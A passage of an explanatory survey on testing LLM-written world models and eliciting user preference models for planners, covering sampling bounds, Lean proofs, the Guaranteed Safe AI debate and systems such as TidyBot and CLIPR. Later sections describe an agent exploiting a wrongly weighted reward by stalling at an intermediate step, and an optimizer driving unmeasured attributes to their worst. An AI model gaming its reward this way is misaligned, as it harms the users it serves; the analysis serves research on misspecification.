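| 0.1% | 96% | 82% | 37% |

N is the number of games, not the number of transitions, because the transitions in one game aren't independent. Rerunning the same recordings after each repair doesn't increase N. To reduce the chance of missing a rule to 5%, a tester needs about 3/r fresh games, or 117 for the tie-break.

Aguilar Martín estimates the expected loss by multiplying this probability by the loss the omission causes. With 40 games and an omission that causes a loss of 9.1 points, the expected loss is about 3.3 points. It is close to zero for common rules and approaches 9.1 points for very rare ones, provided that competent players still reach the situations where the rule applies.

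An engineer doesn't know r for a rule that nobody has thought of. A companion result uses only the number of clean games. Let m be the probability that a new game exposes any error in the model. If m is greater than some value x, then N games all come out clean with probability at most (1 − x)^N, which is less than e^(−xN). Setting e^(−xN) equal to a small number d and solving for x gives

x = ln(1/d) / N

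If all N games are clean, a tester can therefore conclude with confidence 1 − d that m is at most ln(1/d)/N. At 95% confidence, the limit is 7.5% after 40 clean games, 1.5% after 200 and 0.15% after 2,000. Aguilar Martín proves this for functions that infer hidden information, but the same argument works for any error that a sampled game would expose.

The world model must be final before anyone draws the sample. If the language model has repaired the program to fit the same recordings, a clean result is much weaker evidence. A version of the bound covers this case, but it gets weaker as the program gets longer. For a program of 10,000 bits (about 1.25 kilobytes), it gives no information until the sample exceeds about 6,900 games. Testing the finished program on new games requires far fewer, only a few hundred.

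The limit also applies only to games played the way the sample was. A planner chooses its moves deliberately, so it can reach a faulty part of the model far more often than a random player does. If players have at most b options per move and make at most k moves in a game, the planner can reach that part up to b^k times as often. In Leduc poker, b is 3 and k is 8, so the factor can reach 6,561. After 8,000 random games without an error, the limit for random play is 0.037%. Multiplied by 6,561, it exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee about competent play.

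That is the worst case, and the risk is much lower in Leduc poker. In 200 games between competent players, all 1,259 situations where the hidden cards mattered had also come up in the random games.

### Testing where the planner goes

To show how bad the mismatch can be, Aguilar Martín invented a game called Beacon. Each of two players has to make eight correct moves to survive until the last round, where each guesses the other's hidden type. Competent players always get there, but random players do so only once in 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín then wrote an inference function that is wrong only in the last round. A player using it lost all 1,200 matches. Three tests of the function gave these results:

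| Test | Checks | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random games | 8,156 | 0 |
| 1,999 random games and one by a trusted player | 8,190 | 4 |
| Adversarial search | 34 | 2 |

The trusted player uses the true rules and the same kind of search as the planner that will use the model. One of its games was enough, because the trusted player always reaches the last round. Generating the games with the untested model would be less safe, because its planner would never try a move that the model wrongly treats as illegal.

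The bound also extends to a mixed sample. If each test game has a chance q of coming from the trusted player, the error rate in that player's games is at most ln(1/d)/(qN), which is 3% at 95% confidence for 200 games and q = ½. This bound applies only to the trusted player's games, so a planner with a different style may still run into errors that the trusted player never encounters.

Adversarial search doesn't need a trusted player. It explores the true game, deepest positions first, and compares the model with the game at each position until it finds an error. It needed only 17 positions in Beacon, but Beacon is unusually easy because every wrong move ends the game, leaving a single path to follow. In most games the number of paths grows exponentially, and a search that stops early may miss errors in positions it hasn't reached.

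If a world is small enough, a program can check the model on every reachable state and transition. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable states and 16,167 transitions, and a synthesized program that had passed the random test gave the right answer everywhere a planner would consult it. Its only mistake was to list legal moves in 880 positions where the game was already over. The original kitchen example has 33 reachable states and would be easy to check in the same way. One version of the board game Trike has more than three million, and the chess variant has far more.

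A test also has to cover every function the planner relies on. Aguilar Martín asked a language model to write a version of tic-tac-toe in which one square stays hidden from both players, without specifying which square. The program predicted every sampled transition correctly, but its function for determining what each player can see was right in only 2% of cases. Transition tests compare complete states, so they can't detect this kind of error.

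All these tests need a source of correct answers. In a game, the referee can provide them, but in a kitchen they have to come from people, a trusted simulator or the kitchen itself. Checking *invariants*, conditions that should hold in every state, requires less information. For example, an engineer might declare that every item is in exactly one place. Checking this condition would catch the missing delete effect that leaves the plate both on the counter and in the microwave, but not the missing (clear ?x).

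*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* bases its acceptance test on such conditions and acknowledges that a "verified" program satisfies them but may still have the wrong rules.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

Unlike a sample, a proof can cover infinitely many cases. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies proofs to *generalized plans*, which are programs that produce a plan for every task in a domain. In the Spanner domain, for example, a man has to tighten loose nuts at a gate using spanners that each work only once. A generalized plan is to walk from the shed to the gate, pick up every spanner on the way, and use a different one for each nut.

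In earlier work, such programs solved every test task in 14 domains, but people had to work out by hand whether they would solve all other tasks. Stein and colleagues automated this step with Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. A translation program first converts the PDDL domain into Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, then writes the generalized plan and a proof that, for every task that satisfies the stated constraints, each action in the resulting plan is possible when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal.

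Lean's kernel, a small program that is easier to trust than a language model, checks the proof and rejects it if GPT-5.6 Sol has made a mistake in it. The method produced a plan and a valid proof for 12 of 13 domains.

The theorem doesn't depend on the sample of tasks, so the problem of rare rules disappears, but only for rules in the PDDL. If the kitchen's "pick-up" action omitted the precondition (clear ?x), Lean would accept a proof that the robot can always warm the plate in three actions, because that is true in the faulty model.

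The theorem also assumes that the tasks meet certain constraints. In Spanner, these include a one-way path from the shed to the gate, with all the usable spanners along it. The theorem doesn't apply if the building has a side door or somebody has left a spanner outside. People supply these constraints, along with certain invariants, and the kernel can't check whether they fit the real tasks.

A language model can also introduce errors when it writes the formal model that a checker will use. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans and their settings into a formal model, and a model checker then checked whether each plan was valid. The checker's result was correct in 95.9% of cases, excluding the 6.9% of translations it couldn't process. GPT-5 was correct in 99.6% of cases when it judged the same plans directly. Some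 of the formal models passed verification even though they didn't reflect what the plan was meant to do.

In this experiment, the translation lost more accuracy than the checker gained. Formal checking can still be useful, because a person can inspect a formal model and repeat the check.

### Can anyone verify a model against the physical world?

Some researchers want formal guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It has three components:

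- a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a specification of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier that produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so its value depends largely on how well people can justify that model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a range of world models, from learned simulators that nobody can inspect to models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws.

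Andrew Dickson disputes that the stronger end of this range is achievable. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that proofs are about symbols, and that applying one to a physical system requires accurate rules and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. People lack both for the most serious threats; for example, nobody can predict from first principles what an arbitrary piece of synthetic DNA would do in a human body. Machines also wear out, and people can tamper with them after the proof is finished.

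Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to such criticisms in early 2025. In her view, the approach offers guarantees that depend on explicit assumptions, rather than certainty about the world. She added that people can examine and improve these assumptions, and that the guarantees can be limits on the probability of harm.

Both sides therefore agree that a proof is only as reliable as the model it uses, but they disagree about how accurate a model of a dangerous physical system can be and whether a guarantee based on an imperfect model is worth having.

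A model can support a guarantee even if it is vague about how likely each outcome is, as long as its list of outcomes is complete. Suppose the kitchen model allows two outcomes of "heat": the plate gets hot, or the fuse blows. If nothing else can happen in the real kitchen, a plan that is safe in both cases is safe there too.

Trials are still needed to test whether the model's list of outcomes is complete. One unlisted outcome refutes the model, but no number of clean trials can prove that the list is complete. After 200 independent trials without an unlisted outcome, the earlier bound limits the chance of one in the next trial to 1.5%, at 95% confidence and under the same conditions. If none of the trials used a cup with a metal rim, they provide no evidence about whether such a cup would cause sparks.

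Since 2024, progress has been faster on proofs than on models. GPT-5.6 Sol's Lean proofs suggest that the verifier may no longer be the hardest component to build, at least for small domains. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents, and concluded that writing a correct specification is the bottleneck. They gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because each of the seven rests on only one or two studies.

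The proposal is most convincing for software, where the model and the environment can be the same program. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* makes this point about its own simulated worlds, where any remaining error is in the declared rules or in the system's perception of its surroundings. A company could use the code of its booking system as the world model for an agent that makes bookings. Dickson's objection is much harder to answer for biology, where no such code exists and a mistake could do the most damage.

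## Extracting a model of what the user wants

Even a perfect world model can't determine which of several valid plans the user would like best, so a planner also needs a preference model. Kambhampati and colleagues propose also extracting approximate preference models from language models, provided that people check and refine them before a planner uses them.

### Forms a planner can use

The table shows four common forms of preference model, using the kitchen.

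| Form | Example | How a planner uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | the cup belongs on the shelf, or failing that on the counter | picks the highest-ranked option it can reach |
| Weighted sum of features | 1 per action, plus 3 per minute of waiting | looks for the plan with the lowest total |
| Soft goals with penalties | the plate ends up on the counter, or the plan costs 3 more | adds the penalty if the plan misses the goal |
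| Rules in words | "keep the things I use every day within reach" | needs a language model to apply or translate them |

A ranking is easy for a user to give, but it doesn't show how strong each preference is. A planner therefore can't work out whether getting the cup onto the shelf is worth two extra actions. A weighted sum settles such questions by giving each plan the cost

C = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

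Each feature f measures a property of the plan, such as its number of actions, and the weight w expresses how much the user minds that property. A soft goal is a feature that equals 1 if the plan misses the goal and 0 otherwise.

Simple weighted sums fail when features interact. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) describes a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it could startle her. Any weights that favour both speed and silence rank the fast, silent robot highest. To avoid this, the modeller has to know about the interaction in advance and add a feature for it.

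Rules written in ordinary language can express such exceptions easily, but a classical planner can't use them directly. A language model has to either apply the rules to each decision or translate them into costs and constraints, and it can make mistakes in both cases.

### What most people want and what this user wants

Some preferences are so widely shared that nobody states them. For example, people don't want an unused knife left on the toaster, but the classical planner occasionally left one there in the household tests. GPT-4's plans rarely included such actions, and Guan and colleagues take this as a sign that language models know about implicit human preferences.

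The planner can choose the toaster if the world model allows it as a resting place and every action carries the same penalty, because the toaster is then as good as the counter. Guan and colleagues didn't report how often this happened, so the observation is only suggestive. But a language model could write a penalty for odd resting places once, and the planner could then apply it to every plan.

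General knowledge is much less useful for predicting where a particular person keeps her shirts. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) tested this on 96 tidying scenarios, each with two to five places to put things. When a version of GPT-3 was given only the objects and the places, it put 45.6% of new objects where the user wanted them. Random guessing would have scored roughly 30%. When the model was also given a few examples of the user's own placements, it scored 91.2%.

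Most of the common-sense placements were reasonable, but they didn't match this user's habits. The benchmark deliberately includes many different ways of sorting, so 45.6% may understate how well common-sense placement would work in an average home.

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) used two public household datasets in which annotators had given different answers for the same kind of object or request, so they had to replace the labels with those of a single invented user. A language model can learn from text how common each answer is, but it needs evidence about a particular user to predict which answer that user would give.

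### A language model as the judge

One early way to use such evidence was to have a language model stand in for the user. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, did this with GPT-3 while training agents by reinforcement learning. The user says once what she wants, in a description or a few labelled examples. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agent completes an episode, such as a negotiation over books, hats and balls.
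2. A program turns the episode into text and combines it with a description of the task, the user's examples and a question, such as whether the agent negotiated stubbornly.
3. GPT-3 answers yes or no, and the program converts the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward.

For the negotiation, GPT-3 received three examples with short explanations. Its rewards were correct 90% of the time on average across four negotiating styles, compared with 50% for a conventional classifier trained on the same examples without the explanations. The classifier needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3. In a simpler game about splitting money, GPT-3 did well with one explained example, but its accuracy fell by almost 32% on average without the explanation.

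In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style and labelled three examples of it. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well the trained agents matched that style. Agents trained on their labels averaged 3.72, and agents trained on the reversed labels averaged 1.56. This shows that the labels had an effect, but an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline.

A planner could use the same kind of judge to score finished plans, but a yes-or-no answer can't rank two acceptable plans. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using the probabilities the language model gives to its words as a finer reward. The preference model also stays inside the language model, so the user can't read it or correct individual lines.

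### Rules from a few examples

TidyBot, a robot system by Wu and colleagues, produces a preference model that people can read. A program writes the user's examples as lines of Python, such as a command that puts a yellow shirt in the drawer. The language model completes a comment that summarizes the code, for example that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then uses this summary to select places for new objects.

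Accuracy on new objects was 91.2% when the language model first wrote down a rule from the examples, and 78.5% when it skipped this step. Summaries written by people raised accuracy to 97.5%. Older language models did worse on new objects because they often listed the example objects instead of finding a general rule.

Wu and colleagues also asked 40 people to compare TidyBot's placements with those of the next-best method, which matched objects by the similarity of their names. The participants preferred TidyBot's placements in 46.9% of comparisons and the other method's in 19.1%, and had no preference in the rest. But they were judging which placements fitted someone else's examples, so the study doesn't show how well TidyBot captures the participants' own preferences.

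On a real robot, TidyBot put away 85% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object that the overhead cameras had located. The failures came from the cameras, the image classifier and the robot's movements.

A few examples often fit more than one rule. If a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer while two dark shirts go in the closet, the user may be sorting by colour or keeping her work shirts apart from everything else. The summary gives one rule, with no indication that another would fit just as well.

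### Asking the user

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced GATE, in which a language model asks the user open-ended questions to find out what they want, then consults the transcript when it makes decisions. The paper found that GATE was sometimes more accurate and less work for users than having them write their own prompts or label examples.

CLIPR, the system by Hyk and Saisubramanian, turns the conversation into a list of rules that it can reuse:

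1. An engineer supplies about ten sample requests with possible actions, but without the right answers.
2. The language model looks for differences between the actions that the user hasn't yet commented on, such as whether a drink is hot or cold.
3. It asks about one of them, and continues until it judges that it knows enough or reaches a limit on questions.
4. It writes numbered rules, such as always serving drinks cold.
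5. Once the rules are in use, a program tracks how many decisions match the user's preferences. If the latest batch falls well below the average so far, the language model can ask another question and propose new rules.
6. The new rules replace the old ones only if they do at least as well on decisions the system has already made.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR with four language models from Anthropic and OpenAI on kitchen requests, putting away household objects, and fetching drinks and snacks. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, simulated the user and answered from a fixed list of preferences. The comparison included CIPHER, a 2024 method that infers preferences from the user's corrections. The table shows how often each method chose the action the simulated user preferred.

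| Method | Evidence about the user | Kitchen requests | Putting away | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | none | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| TidyBot | labelled examples | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| GATE | conversation | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| CIPHER (better version) | corrections | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| CLIPR | conversation and results of decisions | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

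Conversation helped most with fetching, where the simulated user had a strict ranking, such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite. A user can state a whole ranking in one sentence, while a handful of examples can't reveal all of it. Putting objects away was hard for every method. Each object had eight possible places, and CLIPR still chose the wrong place more than half the time.

Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute CLIPR's lead over GATE to its explicit rules. But CLIPR could also ask follow-up questions when its decisions went wrong, whereas GATE had only the initial conversation, so the rules may not account for the whole difference. Hyk and Saisubramanian also report that CLIPR needed up to 96% fewer calls to the language model than CIPHER. It may not save the user as much work, because CLIPR assumes that the user accepts or corrects every decision.

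They then ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30. After answering up to five questions, the participants tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER on 55 kitchen scenarios. In the 14 that resembled the sample requests, CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. In the other 41, which involved new objects or circumstances, CLIPR was right 87.3% of the time, GATE 85.3% and CIPHER 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE wasn't statistically significant.

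Participants also found that CLIPR took less effort and was less frustrating, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. However, the study used a fixed preference profile across all three methods, and each scenario had one labelled answer, so the accuracy figures may measure how well the methods recorded stated preferences rather than discovered unstated ones. With simulated users, CLIPR's advantage was inconsistent, since GATE scored 100% on the 14 familiar scenarios and CLIPR scored 94.6%.

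Written rules also aren't tied to one language model. Many that one model wrote worked about as well when another applied them. The check on new rules offers some protection against bad answers. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers to the follow-up questions, CLIPR rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes.

### Spoken feedback from users with paralysis

Answering many questions is a serious burden for some users. Shankar and colleagues worked with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and ALS. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen, and gave their preferences for how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far it should stay from the user.

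Each participant tried three ways of doing this:

| Method | Time | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | chose settings for seven situations |
| Pairwise comparison | stopped at 30 min | compared about 41 of 153 pairs of settings |
| Free comments, spoken or typed | 6 min 16 s | gave 73 words of feedback on average |

At the same pace, comparing all 153 pairs would have taken almost two hours. Participants rated the comments as less demanding than the comparisons on every part of a standard workload questionnaire.

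The advantage over the settings questionnaire was much smaller. Participants rated the comments as less mentally and physically demanding, but the comments took two minutes longer, and average ratings of effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who was already exhausted from the pairwise comparisons. They argue that comments are still more practical in the long run because someone has to write a new questionnaire for every new robot or situation.

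Gemini 2.5 Flash turns comments into settings by first relating them to the person's needs, using a framework from occupational therapy. It then writes a default for each setting, any exceptions, and the reason for each. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance but stay further away when approaching from the side, because a participant felt uncomfortable with it there. Finally, the model converts these statements into decision trees of yes-or-no questions, which a robot's task planner can use directly. The system repeats the process ten times, and GPT-5.1 selects the trees with the fewest structural errors. If none are free of errors, a person reviews them.

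Two experts found that the trees correctly represented all 42 preference statements. This checked only the conversion into trees, so a statement based on a misread comment could still pass. Three occupational therapists judged that the results for all ten participants matched their stated preferences and posed no practical risk. The participants also mostly found the settings appropriate. Nobody compared these settings with those from the other two methods, so the study shows that comments are a workable source of preferences, but not that they lead to better settings.

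### From observed choices to costs

A user can also reveal preferences without stating them. In *PARAssist*, Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) compare the tasks a person does alone with those she asks a robot to do. A model that handles both images and text rates each task on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead or bending down. Logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these ratings into a preference score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the user is to want help with the task. If she says "help me with the laundry", the system multiplies each possible task's preference score by its relevance and suggests the tasks with the highest results.

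In three scenarios based on videos, the user had previously asked for help only with reaching high, only with bending down, or only with lifting heavy things. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the top two suggestions fitted this pattern and helped to start the washing machine. Without the preference score, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in 7 of 10 trials for reaching and 6 of 10 for lifting. Real behaviour usually reflects preferences less clearly than it does in these scenarios. For example, someone may carry her own laundry basket because the robot is busy, rather than because she likes to.

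Bayes' rule shows how far such ambiguous evidence should change a system's beliefs. Suppose that most people sort their kitchen things by type, with all the cups on one shelf, while others sort by frequency of use and keep everyday things on the counter. From this general knowledge, the system starts with a probability of 0.8 that the user sorts by type and 0.2 that she sorts by frequency. It then observes her leaving her favourite cup on the counter. Someone who sorts by type would do this with probability 0.3, and someone who sorts by frequency would do it with probability 0.9. The probability that she sorts by frequency is now

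(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

If she does it again, the probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.9²) / (0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.3²) = 0.162 / 0.234 ≈ 0.69

Two observations are enough to outweigh the initial assumption. The calculation treats them as independent given her way of sorting. If she left the cup out both times because the shelf was wet, the second observation adds much less evidence about how she sorts.

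The planner can use these probabilities as costs. To warm the plate, the robot first has to take the cup off it and put the cup somewhere. Suppose the kitchen now has a shelf for cups, and a hard constraint keeps the cup out of the microwave. Putting the cup on the shelf or on the counter gives a plan of five actions, each costing 1. If the user minds a cup in the wrong place as much as four extra actions, the expected costs are:

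| Observed choices | Probability of sorting by frequency | Cup on shelf | Cup on counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 5 + 4 × 0.20 = 5.8 | 5 + 4 × 0.80 = 8.2 |
| one | 0.43 | 5 + 4 × 0.43 = 6.7 | 5 + 4 × 0.57 = 7.3 |
| two | 0.69 | 5 + 4 × 0.69 = 7.8 | 5 + 4 × 0.31 = 6.2 |

The planner should choose the shelf until the second observation, then switch to the counter. The penalty should depend on where the cup is at the end of the plan. If it applied to every "put-down" action, the planner would also avoid briefly resting the cup on the counter.

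The planner should receive the probabilities, not just the most likely rule. Suppose the penalty for leaving an unwanted cup on the counter is only 2, while the penalty for making the user fetch her favourite cup from the shelf is still 4. After one observation, the expected total penalty is 5 + 2 × 0.57 ≈ 6.1 for the counter plan and 6.7 for the shelf plan. The counter is the better choice, even though the user still probably sorts by type. A system that had recorded only "sorts by type" would put the cup on the shelf.

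CLIPR's rules have no probabilities attached, and Hyk and Saisubramanian leave explicit uncertainty to future work. They describe another system, MAPLE, that keeps a probability distribution over possible preferences. Probabilities can help decide when to ask the user a question. With the original costs and one observation, the shelf plan has an expected penalty of 4 × 0.43 ≈ 1.7. Asking where the cup belongs would remove that penalty, so asking is worthwhile if answering would bother the user less than 1.7 extra actions.

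## When a preference model is wrong, and how to check it

An engineer can test a world model by carrying out an action and looking at the result. If the model wrongly lets the robot lift a plate with a cup on it, the cup falls. But when the robot leaves the cup somewhere the user dislikes, there is no visible failure. Only the user can tell whether a preference model is right, and even she may not know what she wants until she sees it, may answer the same question differently on different days, and may never mention what seems obvious to her.

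### Five kinds of error

A perfect world model does not prevent these errors. Suppose the shelf for cups is far from the microwave, so using it takes two extra actions, one to go there and one to come back. The cup still can't go in the microwave, and the preference model gives each action a penalty of 1. The total penalty for warming the plate is 5 if the robot puts the cup on the counter and 7 if it uses the shelf, so the planner chooses the counter.

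This user cuts raw chicken on the counter, and finding a drinking cup there is as bad for her as ten extra actions, so the costs for her are 15 and 7. The world model correctly predicted that the cup would end up on the counter, VAL accepted the plan, and every action worked. The cup's position, unlike the metal rim, is already in the state, but the preference model assigns no cost to it, so the planner will make the same choice at every meal.

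This is an omitted consideration, one of five common kinds of error:

| Error | In the preference model | What this user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Average taste | cups belong with the other cups | her favourite cup beside the kettle |
| Omitted consideration | only the number of actions counts | no cup where she cuts raw meat |
| Wrong weight | a minute's wait costs as much as one action | a minute's wait costs as much as ten |
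| Stretched rule | "always serve drinks cold", learned from juice and cola | hot tea |
| Outdated preference | coffee at seven | no coffee, since last month |

A wrong weight can do more damage than its size suggests, especially if it rewards a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose a robot that works all day earns 10 points for serving a hot meal and 1 point for every minute a plate is in the microwave. After serving, it has to wait an hour before it can start the next meal. Serving earns about 10 points an hour, while leaving the plate in the microwave earns 60, so the robot never serves the meal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a similar case in which an agent maximizes its average reward over a long time. The agent averages a twentieth of the final reward by staying at the intermediate step, and less than that by finishing. A planner that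 has to reach a fixed goal can't stall in this way, but a wrong weight can still make it choose a bad route.

### Optimizing a measure that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission does serious harm. Their model makes these assumptions:

- the user cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better for her;
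- the attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can't raise them all indefinitely;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the robot's measure rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one;
- the robot keeps improving the measure until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts.

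That final state isn't necessarily bad for the user. The main theorem adds a condition: for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, the user's utility ends up below any given level if some ignored attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is also necessary for this guarantee of harm. Diminishing returns are a common reason for the condition to hold.

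Suppose a robot has eight hours of battery a day to divide between cleaning and cooking. If it cleans for *a* hours and cooks for *b* hours, the user's utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the last. The theorem's attributes are ln *a* and ln *b*, which can fall very low. The robot's measure of utility is ln *a*, which leaves out cooking.

| Hours cleaning | Hours cooking | Robot's measure | User's utility |
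|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.69 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.79 | 2.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 7.9 | 0.1 | 2.07 | −0.24 |
| 7.99 | 0.01 | 2.08 | −2.53 |

Moving the first two hours from cooking to cleaning raises both the measure and the user's utility. After that, the measure keeps rising while her utility falls. The last step raises the measure by about 0.01 and lowers her utility by 2.29. If the robot had to cook for at least an hour a day, her utility could fall no lower than 1.95, which is still below where she started.

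The harm here comes from how far the robot can push the trade. It doesn't come from the planner picking options whose value is overestimated, since the robot measures cleaning exactly. A planner that chooses between a counter and a shelf can't push the trade far, but one that runs a household for months might. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore lists the result among arguments for limiting how strongly a system optimizes an objective that may be wrong.

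One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is for the robot to leave every ignored attribute as it is, so that any gain in a suitable measure is a real gain. But when all eight hours are in use, keeping cooking at six hours leaves the robot no extra time for cleaning. It is also hard to hold the ignored attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

The other remedy is to let the user update the measure at regular intervals. She would start by measuring cleaning, because at two hours an extra hour is worth more there, and change the measure when the hours are equal. This reliably helps her only if the robot doesn't waste what it takes from ignored attributes and doesn't change the world faster than she can respond. If the robot does waste what it takes, the best she can do in the worst case is switch the robot off immediately.

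### Can language models find what users leave out?

Omissions would matter less if language models could work out unstated preferences themselves. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can do this by asking questions. A simulated user has one to three hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food, and asks for something like restaurant recommendations in Mumbai. The assistant may ask up to ten questions, which the user answers truthfully without volunteering anything more. After each answer, the assistant drafts a recommendation and a judge decides whether it satisfies every hidden preference. The conversation ends when the judge accepts a draft.

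The table gives the range of success rates for four small assistants: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Topic | One hidden preference | Three hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93–100% | 87–93% |
| Personal finance | 80–87% | 70–87% |
| Pet ownership | 80–93% | 67–73% |
| Restaurants | 77–90% | 20–67% |
| Shopping | 53–73% | 17–50% |

The order of the questions affected how soon the assistant learned a preference. In the Mumbai example, GPT-4o mini began with broad questions and learned about the spicy food on its third question. Qwen asked about regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and learned about it on its fifth. But the most common errors came after the assistant had found a preference. It forgot or contradicted the preference later in the conversation, or only partly accounted for it in the recommendation. An explicit preference model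 should help, because a planner applies the stored preference every time.

The numbers are less reliable than they look because GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. When three Claude models reviewed the judge's work, they found by majority vote that it had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations. A single mistaken approval among up to ten drafts counts as a success. The simulated user is also easier to question than a real one because it answers from a short, fixed, explicit list of preferences.

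An assistant that can't ask questions has to find clues in its surroundings. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains 205 scenarios built around actions on an iPhone. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's earbuds to listen to a podcast, one earbud each. The agent has to connect the earbuds, notice that the sound is in stereo and shifted to one side, and correct both settings. Other scenarios involve privacy, accessibility or actions that can't be undone.

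GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 met every requirement in 39.5% of scenarios, and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5%. More time to reason added at most about 1.5 percentage points. In many partial failures, the agent acted without first looking at information available to it.

The scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so these figures don't show that agents miss something in half of ordinary requests. The test also relied on one language model to simulate the phone and another to mark the results. The researchers used requirements they expected most people to share, and they acknowledge that these may not represent users of other ages and cultures. The benchmark therefore tests whether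 an agent overlooks a consideration, but not whether it wrongly applies average tastes to an individual.

### Language models as stand-ins for particular people

If a language model could judge reliably on behalf of one person, engineers could use it to check her preference model without disturbing her. The most direct evidence comes from comparing such judgments with what real people said they preferred. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave GPT-4 a person's profile and asked which of two answers that person would choose, so guessing would be right half the time.

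| Source of the choices | GPT-4 correct | GPT-4 correct when at least 80% certain | Share of cases where it was that certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of chatbot conversations | 73% | about 90% | 12% |
| Opinion surveys | 64% | about 80% | 16% |
| Responses to distressing news articles | 59% | too few cases | under 1% |

On a fourth dataset GPT-4 scored 95%, but the profile more or less contained the answer. On the other datasets, the main difficulty was that the profile often contained little relevant to the question. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't reveal which drinks she likes. People did about as well as GPT-4 with the same information. On 300 survey questions, the majority vote of three people was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

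Newer models may use profiles better than GPT-4, but no model can extract information that a profile doesn't contain. GPT-4's stated certainty helped identify the cases where the profile was enough. A system could rely on the stand-in for those cases and ask the user about the rest, which in this experiment would have been at least five cases in six.

A newer test, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the profile. It tested reward models, which score answers by how much people would probably like them, and general language models acting as judges. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met a particular user's criteria and one written to avoid them. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate judge, picking the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic.

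The judges didn't see the user's profile, so they could do well only where her criteria overlapped with general taste. But the test may overstate how much general taste reveals about individuals, because a judge could have picked some of the right answers on general quality alone. Ma and colleagues intended the two answers to be equally good apart from the personal criteria, but human raters scored the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 5 lower for helpfulness.

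### Predicting choices the user has already made

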